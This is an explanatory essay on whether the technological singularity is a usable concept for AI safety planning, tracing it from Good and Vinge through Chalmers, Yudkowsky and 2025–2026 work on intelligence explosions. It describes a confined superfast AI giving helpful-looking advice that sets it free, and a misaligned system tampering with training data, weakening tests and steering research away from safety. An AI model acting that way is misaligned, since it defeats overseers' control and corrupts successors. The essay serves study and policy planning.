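# Is the technological singularity a usable concept for AI safety planning, and what would it mean to reach it safely?

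## What people have meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed future break in history caused by runaway technical progress or smarter-than-human machines. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, such as by going to infinity. Popular writers more often think of the centre of a black hole. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, inherited the term from futurists and science-fiction writers, along with a good deal of confusion about what it means. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings found in the literature. They include exponential growth in technology, the arrival of superhuman minds, and progress that becomes infinite on a finite date, though Sandberg thinks few people, if any, find the last plausible.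 He also notes that some critics want to avoid the word altogether.

The nine are different claims about the world, so one can be true while another is false. A government's preparations for one might be useless for another.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technological change through Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. His one-sentence account is the only record of the conversation. Ulam did not make clear who had put it that way, though later writers credit von Neumann. He also did not mention intelligent machines or say when the singularity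 might come.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the underlying idea back to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology at large, based on the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later expected the rate of progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025.

Unlike Adams and Ulam, the British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism based on intelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many later writers date to 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion"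 that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000.

Good's premises establish that each machine can design a better one, but not how much better or how quickly. This gap comes up repeatedly in later disputes. A machine that needed ten years to design a successor one per cent cleverer than itself would satisfy the premises without causing an intelligence explosion.

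Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the arrival of a machine like Good's. In a 1983 magazine article, partly reprinted in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), he compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole and predicted that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, gave the idea its best-known form. It listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so close that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

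Vinge expected sudden acceleration, by analogy with evolution. Most animals solve new problems no faster than natural selection can. Humans can run a "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such simulations faster still would open a similar gap between itself and us. He therefore defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to meet this limit on prediction, because their job is to write specific stories about the future and they had begun to see an opaque wall across it. Von Neumann seemed to him to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

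The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word famous with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and changed its meaning again. He used it for a period in which technology changes so fast that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As Fisher and Severini explain, each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-curve, but the next one builds on it and grows faster, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil traces this growth back through the evolution of brains to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, and projects it forward to a fusion of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

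### Three schools

By 2007, popular writing had mixed these ideas together, which Eliezer Yudkowsky found "very annoying". Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and he set out to separate the ideas in a 2007 blog post for the institute. He described three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

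The school of accelerating change, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, argues that people underestimate future change. They expect about as much change as they have seen in the past, but advances in technology speed up later advances. The strong form of this view holds that technical change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when particular technologies, including AI, will arrive.

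Yudkowsky calls Vinge's view of the singularity the "event horizon", after the boundary around a black hole from inside which no light escapes. On this view, human brains have produced all technical and social progress so far, and once technology improves on those brains, the future will become stranger than new gadgets alone could make it. The strong version is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent, just as predicting the next move of the chess computer Deep Blue requires playing at its level.

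Good and Yudkowsky himself belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core idea is a feedback loop in which intelligence creates technology that improves intelligence. The strong claim uses an analogy with nuclear physics, where a chain reaction runs away when each fission triggers, on average, more than one further fission. It holds that if each improvement in intelligence likewise triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, intelligence will keep increasing, producing minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before physical limits stop the process.

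The core claims are compatible, but the strong versions contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This forecast contradicts the strong event horizon, which holds that nobody can predict what smarter minds will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, under which progress should leave the old curve and run at the speed of transistors once machines do the research. Kurzweil's own dates raise the same problem over a shorter period. He expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, so his curves continue smoothly for sixteen years after machines match people. Vinge thought that more intelligent machines would follow human-level ones shortly, and that we could not predict what came after. Even the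 strong event horizon and the strong intelligence explosion contradict each other, since predicting that intelligence will keep increasing until it meets physical limits is a prediction about what happens beyond the horizon.

Vinge was less strict than the school that Yudkowsky put him in. In his essay he discards the models but still guesses at the post-human world, where humans could be extinct and superhuman minds may copy and merge parts of themselves. (His window of 2005 to 2030 is consistent with the strong claim, since one can forecast when the singularity will arrive without knowing what will follow it.) Danaylov places him in the intelligence-explosion school as much as in the one Yudkowsky chose, and Sandberg finds several of the nine meanings in this one essay, so the schools are better for classifying claims than people.

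The strong version of the event horizon view is hard to use for planning. If nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, there is no basis for judging one preparation better than another. The core claim, that the future will be very strange, is easier to plan around because it doesn't rule out all prediction.

### A common form, and three curves

Eden, Moor and colleagues later gave all these claims a common form in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the singularity idea, uses this form in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). As he describes it, a singularity hypothesis names a quantity, claims that its growth will accelerate, and claims that the acceleration will produce a discontinuity in human history.

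The quantity that is supposed to grow is open to dispute. Eden and colleagues distinguish two scenarios that they regard as very different. In one, software minds improve themselves until they far surpass people. In the other, enhancement technologies turn people into a posthuman race that has overcome ageing and disease. Thorstad considers only the general intelligence of machines, and grants for the sake of argument that such a quantity exists.

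"Accelerates" is just as loose, because it covers curves that behave quite differently.

Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period. Thorstad notes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. The yearly additions get larger, so growth accelerates in absolute terms only, and the total never reaches infinity.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity rises, and the quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings fits into a finite time. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. Such a model can be useful even if intelligence never becomes infinite. Sandberg argues that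 it can describe growth accurately for a while, until some factor that it leaves out takes over.

Logistic growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad uses shows it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The ceiling was hard to see in the middle of that rise. A well-known 1960 model, based on a hyperbola fitted to the population figures, predicted an infinite population in 2026.

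That failure is a warning about method more than about AI. The early parts of these curves can look much alike, so an observer can't tell from a record of fast growth alone which curve the world is on. Some futurists even applied the word "singularity" to the middle of the S-curve, where change is fastest and begins to slow. Yudkowsky objected that people who use the word this way define a moment but draw no consequence from it.

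With the curves in hand, the four historical senses fit the common form as follows.

| Sense | Quantity | How it accelerates | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's remark | Technical progress and changes in human life | "Ever accelerating", with no curve given | Human affairs cannot continue in their known form |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence of machines | Each machine designs a better one; most later models make this hyperbolic | Machines leave human intelligence far behind and take over invention |
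| Limit on prediction | Intelligence of machines, networks or enhanced people | Greater minds create greater minds on ever shorter timescales | Human models of the future stop working |
| Kurzweil's accelerating change | Power of technology, above all of computing | Exponentially, through a cascade of S-curves | Technology transforms human life irreversibly, around 2045 |

The last column mixes two kinds of break. Three of the entries describe a change in the world, while the limit on prediction describes a change in what forecasters can foresee. Forecasters could reach that limit while daily life went on much as before, or not reach it even during an upheaval, if people had foreseen the upheaval in detail.

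The middle component may not be necessary. Sandberg describes a case in which machine intelligence grows at a constant pace while human intelligence stands still. People are poor at telling one sub-human level of ability from another, so they notice little for a long time. Then the machines pass through the rather narrow range of human abilities in a short time. This would feel like an explosion to onlookers, although the growth had not accelerated. A safety planner would care about this case as much as about hyperbolic growth, but the common form leaves it out.

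In any of these senses, the change might happen inside one system or small group, or across the whole economy. It might also run on the timescale of computers, human decisions or historical eras. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, calls the transition to superintelligence "takeoff" and distinguishes how fast it goes from whether it happens in a jump. A continuous takeoff can still become very fast.

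### How safety became the aim

Good opens his essay by saying that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He later calls that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Sandberg and Danaylov both quote the passage but stop just before this condition. Speed and safety were thus both part of the idea from the start, but safety took decades to receive as much attention as speed.

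Vinge asked whether people could guide events so as to survive, and was not hopeful. He thought confinement was impractical because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would, given years of its own time, come up with helpful-looking advice that set it free. He also thought that strict built-in rules would make a mind less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. People could still set the initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche, but he admitted that they might not know which push was right.

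The Singularity Institute changed its mind as an organisation. When Yudkowsky helped to found it in 2000, he wanted to bring the singularity about as soon as possible, and he assumed that a mind so intelligent would also be benevolent. Within eight months he had begun to doubt that benevolence follows from intelligence, and he turned to what he called friendly AI. Sandberg records the institute's own definition of the singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. That definition specifies no growth rate or prediction horizon. On this view, the outcome depends almost entirely on what sort of mind people create, and speed matters mainly because it leaves less time to get that right. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

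Several terms from this tradition have outlasted the name "singularity". A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom's 1997 definition, which Danaylov quotes, includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and leaves open whether the system is conscious. *Alignment* means that an AI system has goals and behaviour that the right people would endorse. Writers differ on whether those people are its designers, its users or humanity as a whole. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or some other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. A world in which people survive without any say over their future could therefore qualify.

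*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI to build better AI, whether humans do most of the work or none of it. The phrase often has a narrower meaning, and two systems that the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman compares in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) illustrate the difference. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, within a framework that people had designed and that it never altered. AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some that help train its underlying language model. Under the broad definition, AlphaEvolve already takes part in recursive self-improvement, but AlphaZero does not. For Klainerman, the important claim is about a process that sustains itself without human intervention, and he thinks neither system comes close to that.

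### The word in 2025 and 2026

Alignment researchers no longer use the word "singularity" much, according to AISafety.info, because people have used it so inconsistently. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, states that its sister site LessWrong mostly uses the word to mean an intelligence explosion. Philosophers still argue over the broader notion, with some defending it using refined versions of Good's argument and others calling the word meaningless.

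Technology executives, by contrast, have applied the term to the present. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk, who wrote in February 2025 that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that June, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Both borrowed Vinge's black hole metaphor but changed its meaning. Vinge used it for something that nobody can see into. Klainerman reads the newer statements as describing a point of no return, at which AI can keep improving itself. A person can claim to have crossed that point without claiming that the future is impossible to foresee.

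By the summer of 2026 the announcements no longer agreed. In July Altman declared that the world was now in the singularity, while describing a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. In August the founders of the payments company Stripe dated its beginning to 1 January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has placed humanity in its foothills. Altman's version is the most puzzling, because an exponential curve grows by the same percentage throughout, so no stretch of it is more singular than any other. If the growth is exponential, people need a criterion besides the curve to tell that they have arrived, such as a level of ability or a loss of human control, and these statements do not specify one.

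Anyone who wants to organise safety work around the singularity therefore faces two questions. Is the concept definite enough for people to recognise the event, estimate its chances and choose between preparations for it? And what outcome would count as a safe transition for humanity?

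## The case for keeping the concept

Supporters of the singularity as a planning concept can concede that the word has too many meanings and defend only one. The natural choice is the intelligence explosion, because people can check its mechanism step by step. The philosopher David Chalmers chose this sense, which is Good's, in *The Singularity* (2010). It applies whether or not any quantity becomes infinite. He set aside a loose sense, in which ever faster technical change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

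### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers works with three grades of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the cleverest human. AI++, or superintelligence, exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. A commentator for IEET, the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, heard him present the argument in a talk and complained that he refused to define any of these terms. The paper does define them, though only by comparison with people and mice. The argument runs:

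1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is cautious by the standards of Vinge or Kurzweil. The time limits still matter. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be important, because IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture develops too, so intelligence would eventually reach any level anyway. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), answered that three centuries of rising scores would add 90 points, which is AI+ at best.

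Every step also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban, that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers doesn't count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be almost empty.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation, a simulation of the brain close enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would count as AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. By 2012 he gave this second argument less weight, because intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and only where it did evolve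 would anyone be there to make the argument. Doubts about whether a machine could truly understand anything or be conscious do not affect the premise, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since beyond some point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. Machine learning is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Developers have taken the machine-learning route, so this premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010. To reject it, a critic would have to hold that human intelligence is close to a maximum,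 or that people can build minds up to their own level but not beyond it.

Most of the difficulty is in the third premise. Suppose that the first AI+ system is more intelligent than its creator by some amount δ. Chalmers claims that this system can build a successor that is better again by at least δ, and so on until the sequence reaches AI++. That works only if a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the *proportionality thesis*, and it fills a gap in Good's argument, which leaves open how much better each machine would be. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence a hundredfold. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

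Chalmers expects something closer to the first pattern. He argues that small differences in design ability among humans seem to make large differences to what they design. Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person designs nothing important. This is weak evidence for a claim about machines that nobody has built, but Chalmers makes the claim easier to defend by narrowing it. Proportionality only needs to hold for one type of system over enough generations, not for all possible minds or forever.

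A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences showed how much depends on proportionality with a parody of Good's argument. Suppose people could train a superteacher, better than every existing teacher at everything teachers do. Since teachers also train teachers, the superteacher could produce even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers takes the parody seriously, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and the pupils' brains limit what any teaching can do. A defender of the intelligence explosion can reply that AI designers, unlike teachers, can redesign the pupil's brain. The reply is plausible, but it is a claim about AI engineering that the form of Good's argument does not establish. Chalmers accepts that the prospects for a singularity may depend largely on proportionality, and he was mildly disappointed that none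 of the 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper focused on it. Later critics have challenged the assumption of rapid growth more directly. Thorstad, for example, objects to the claim that recursive self-improvement would keep intelligence growing at the pace an explosion requires.

Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or the machines may choose not to build the next system. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would probably not try to prevent AI+, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. The "absent defeaters" condition is the most useful part of the argument for a planner, even if it can look like an escape clause. It separates how the technology would develop if left alone from what people might decide to do about it.

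He also separates the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*. Suppose a human-level AI designs computer chips and needs two years of work, as it experiences time, to double the speed of its own hardware. The first doubling takes two calendar years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so speed would become infinite after four years, even if the AI became no more intelligent. Either explosion could happen without the other, and physical limits would cut both short. If intelligence ran into diminishing returns, a modest gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed could still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years.

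### Doing without a measure of intelligence

All this assumes that people can measure intelligence and compare it between systems. Several contributors to the symposium doubted this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that any measure humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would matter. His reply is incomplete, because whatever the measure captures must also make machines better at designing machines.

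Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen and Chris Nunn each held that intelligence is more than information-processing. Greenfield feared that AI would leave out understanding, Heylighen embodiment, and Nunn culture. Chalmers replied that his argument never equated intelligence with information-processing. A reader can substitute "understanding" for "intelligence" throughout, and engineers can give an AI a robot body and let it interact with other intelligent systems. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord tied intelligence to classes of computation and argued that a machine in one class can never create a machine in a higher one. But mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a machine could be much more intelligent than Einstein and still belong to that class.

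Chalmers had already given a more thorough answer in the 2010 paper, where he restates the argument in terms of two capacities, G and H, without the word "intelligence". G is self-amplifying, which means that humans can create systems with more G than humans have, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity people care about, and it rises whenever G rises far enough. G might be programming ability, for example, and H some specific kind of reasoning. Absent defeaters, G will explode and so will H, though H can lag far behind. If G grows 10 per cent per generation, and H grows a hundredfold only when G has grown a thousandfold, then H takes 73 generations to grow a hundredfold, while G takes 49.

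This version suits planners better than the original because it replaces one vague question with several more precise ones, such as whether skill at building AI brings skill at science, weapons design or warfare. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness, and regards the strength of such correlations as an open question. With this version, however, planners can't assume that an explosion in programming ability is automatically dangerous. Anyone who says it is has to show which other abilities would come with it.

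Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, colleagues of Yudkowsky at his institute, tried to repair the definition instead. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) they defined intelligence as an agent's capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization", partly to avoid the complaint about human-centred notions. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) explains each part of the phrase. Optimization is the power to steer the future towards outcomes ranked high in some order of preference, as Deep Blue steers a game towards positions that its program labels as wins. "Cross-domain" rules out Deep Blue, which only plays chess, and bees, which build hives but not dams. "Efficient" rules out natural selection, which works across many domains but slowly and with a great deal of computation. The definition doesn't mention humans, so a very alien machine could satisfy it.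 But it is hard to apply to evidence because, as Yudkowsky admits, the power to hit narrow targets doesn't correspond very directly to most of what people can observe in history.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky gets around this by posing the question before settling the definition. Early scientists could ask why fire is hot while using "fire" to mean the bright stuff that came out of a heap of sticks. If they had first defined fire as the release of phlogiston, they would have built a false theory into the question. People can likewise point to whatever it is in brains that plays chess, prices bonds and works out gravity, and ask what would happen if machines had a lot of it and used it to gain more. The quantity to estimate is then the *return on cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it has to get better algorithms,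 faster computers or more computers.

He again uses the nuclear chain reaction as an example. Enrico Fermi ran the first human-made critical reaction in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 further neutrons, a number physicists call k. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, and the reaction was shut down after 28 minutes. Fermi had minutes to react only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same k alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth sustains itself if the return is large enough, but whether anyone has time to react depends on the delay in the loop.

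Yudkowsky does not offer this as proof that minds behave like uranium. He uses it to set out three positions on a spectrum:

- With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each further gain costs exponentially more computing power, so millions of artificial von Neumanns would do only logarithmically more than one, and life would continue mostly as before.
- With k slightly above 1 there is "intelligence combustion". AI systems join a world economy of billions of people and gradually speed it up. Hanson, on this view, predicts that the economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year.
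- With k well above 1 and short delays there is an intelligence explosion. A system rewrites its own software or gets hold of more hardware at once, without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky argues for the intelligence explosion thesis on the grounds that humans gained enormously from agriculture and science but could never reinvest those gains in bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. Whether or not he is right, the three positions differ about what will happen, and evidence can count for or against each of them, unlike the strong event horizon view.

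He also asks people to estimate how fast a system could improve itself if nobody put new obstacles in its way, and only then to consider the obstacles. Otherwise the argument becomes circular, as when someone says that an explosion doesn't matter because regulators would prevent it, then says that regulators don't matter because an explosion is impossible. Governments also need some idea of what would happen without regulation before they have a reason to regulate.

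By 2026, some people who build AI systems had adopted this approach. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Applying this definition doesn't require a general theory of intelligence, and no quantity has to become infinite. The paper's counterpart to k is r, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The paper also lists possible obstacles, including shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months. Estimating r would require figures on how companies divide their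 research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, so the concept gives regulators specific data to request.

### Three loops and who could see them

The length of the delays depends on what AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: AI improves AI software, AI improves chip technology, and AI and robots build more chips. The loops would probably start in that order and add to one another, which gives three kinds of explosion.

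| Explosion | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model, less for later refinements | About 50% | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make the chips | About 75% | The same owners, with indirect power for chip suppliers in places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands |
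| Full-stack | All of the above, plus the labour of building and running chip factories | Years to build new factories | About 90% | Chip owners, suppliers and much of heavy industry, perhaps including China and the Gulf states |

Forethought calls the percentages very rough. They are judgements based on past efficiency gains, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

A software explosion would be the fastest kind and the hardest to detect, because it would run on computers that a company already owns and require no new factories or unusual chip orders. As Chan and colleagues point out, companies use their newest systems internally first, and could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. A government could slow a software explosion with the cooperation of only a handful of firms, but it would have to find out in time. An AI-technology explosion would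 need new chips, so suppliers and their governments would probably notice a change and could hold back equipment. A full-stack explosion would start slowly, and its mines, power stations and factories would be hard to hide. But by that stage so many countries would be involved that no single government could stop it.

The three explosions could also follow one another with gaps between them. In what Forethought calls the bumpy scenario, a software explosion stalls after roughly a thousandfold gain in effective compute (the quantity of computing combined with the efficiency of the software), and slower explosions driven by chips and factories come later. In the rapid scenario, the software gain is a millionfold or more, and it shortens delays in chip-making so much that the next explosion starts before any slowdown. Planners who think of the singularity as one event would have no plan for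 using the pause in the bumpy scenario and might mistake it for the end of the danger.

### Why speed matters to safety

The planning case also needs a reason to think that faster progress makes the transition more dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord gives four such reasons in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he discusses recursive self-improvement in the broad sense. None of them relies on his mathematical analysis of when growth heads for infinity and when it is merely faster than exponential.

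He worries first that capabilities would outrun safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. This could happen without any explosion, as long as capabilities grew faster than the others could keep up. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, put the present doubling time of AI capabilities at roughly four months. At that pace, capabilities would double nine times, growing by a factor of about 500, in the three years it might take to draft a law and bring it into force. Acceleration would widen the gap, though more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI in cyber security, but not in biology, where a virus copies itself while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

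A misaligned system might also corrupt its successors. Pistillo and colleagues write that it could tamper with training data, weaken the tests meant to catch a bad successor, or steer research away from safety. They say this risk does not depend on an intelligence explosion. It comes from letting AI build AI, and would exist even if each generation took ten years. Their evidence is more about the opportunity for corruption than about actual cases. For example, Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people look at about 50. Humans still set the broad direction of research and approve the most consequential decisions. If each generation took less time to build, they would mainly have less time to discover a corrupted line of systems.

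Ord's third concern is that society would lose the chance to learn from moderately capable systems. If each new model is far more capable than the one before, people never see the moderate harms that would have warned them about the severe ones. That chance depends on the size of the step between releases. Society could still learn something from fast progress if it came in many small public releases, but it would learn very little from slow progress that a company kept to itself for years.

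The shape of the growth curve matters most for the fourth reason, that a leader's advantage could widen. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Under steady exponential growth that ratio stays constant, but when growth accelerates the ratio rises, and a small lead can become decisive. Chan and colleagues fear this would undo the checks between companies, between states and within governments, which work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. They also note that technology may spread quickly enough to preserve those checks. Even a decisive lead does not require the leader's capability to approach infinity, only to accelerate for long enough before rivals catch up.

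No item on Ord's list needs a true singularity, and two could arise even in slow progress. The best reason to give the explosion separate attention is timing. If progress is fast but steady, a government can watch what happens, pass laws and correct them, even if it is always somewhat late. An explosion could be over before the government makes its first correction. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Ord's examples of restrictions include monthly limits on capability growth and compulsory pauses at set levels, and someone would have to design both before they were needed.

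The more such work requires people to give up, the more likely an explosion must be to justify it. Chalmers thought that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century was enough for at least a hundred people to be thinking hard about it now. That would take little of society's effort, but compulsory pauses in AI development could delay medical cures and other benefits, so the same 1 per cent might not justify them.

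## The case for dropping the concept

The best defence of the singularity as a planning concept concerns the intelligence explosion, which already has its own name. If planners can describe that mechanism and look for its warning signs without using the word "singularity", the word may add only confusion. Some critics would therefore drop the word but still worry about an intelligence explosion. Others want to drop the concept itself. That position, which philosophers call eliminativism, needs a stronger argument.

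### What is wrong with the word

Recent writers disagree on whether the singularity would be welcome. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a critical survey of speculation about AI, describes it as the point of an irreversible but benevolent merging of human and machine intelligence. *Technological Singularity* (Harillo Pla, 2026) describes it as a scenario in which AI becomes uncontrollable. An official asked to plan for the singularity would have to find out which of these was meant.

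The complaint dates back to at least 1998, when Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), invited 34 people to examine the concept because conversations about it rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test the idea. Thirteen replied, including Bostrom and the writers David Brin and Damien Broderick. One contributor to the resulting *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) thought the word's mathematical associations encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a sudden jump when they should expect an S-curve. The contributor hoped it was not too late to rename the concept.

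Bostrom was still using the word "singularity" in 1998, but he gives it up in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He complains that people have used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it has picked up an almost millenarian aura of techno-utopianism. Most of those meanings are irrelevant to his argument, so he uses the more precise terms "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence". He also wants to separate his case from charts of accelerating growth, which he says someone might find persuasive, because he thinks there are stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously.

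The same objections persuaded George Dvorsky to abandon the word while defending it in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with Ramez Naam for the website io9. Naam, a novelist and futurist whom a magazine had labelled a "Singularity skeptic", had no doubt that smarter-than-human machines were possible. He objected that a singularity is a value going to infinity, and that being twice as clever as a person would not enable a machine to make itself infinitely clever. Dvorsky answered that nobody was claiming infinity, only a rise to a very high level in a short time. Naam replied that people should then stop using the word, because he and Dvorsky were using it to talk about different things and people had made it an all-purpose answer to illness, climate change and poverty. Dvorsky agreed that it was time to retire the word, partly because it described only what people don't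 know about the future.

The new vocabulary settled no other questions for Naam and Dvorsky, because dropping a word does not remove a hazard or show how likely it is. Naam still thought that many algorithmic problems were so hard that exponentially more computing power would bring only steady gains, and Dvorsky was still undecided about a fast takeoff. Both still worried about autonomous weapons and household devices that anyone could hack.

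Dropping the word "singularity" does not remove all the religious overtones either. The magazine Pacific Standard still used the word in the title of its review of Bostrom's book, *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*. The reviewer found that Bostrom's sorting of scenarios sometimes took on "a theological cast", like disputes over whether the Rapture will come before or after the Great Tribulation. The resemblance comes partly from the subject, since any forecast of sudden and total change will sound a little like prophecy. That is a reason to inspect the arguments closely, but it is not evidence that the forecast is false.

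The replacement terms are also vague. In a Gresham College lecture, Wilks (2019) pointed out that Bostrom concedes his preliminary definition of superintelligence is vague. Grba calls both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) vague, and thinks this makes unfounded claims harder to challenge.

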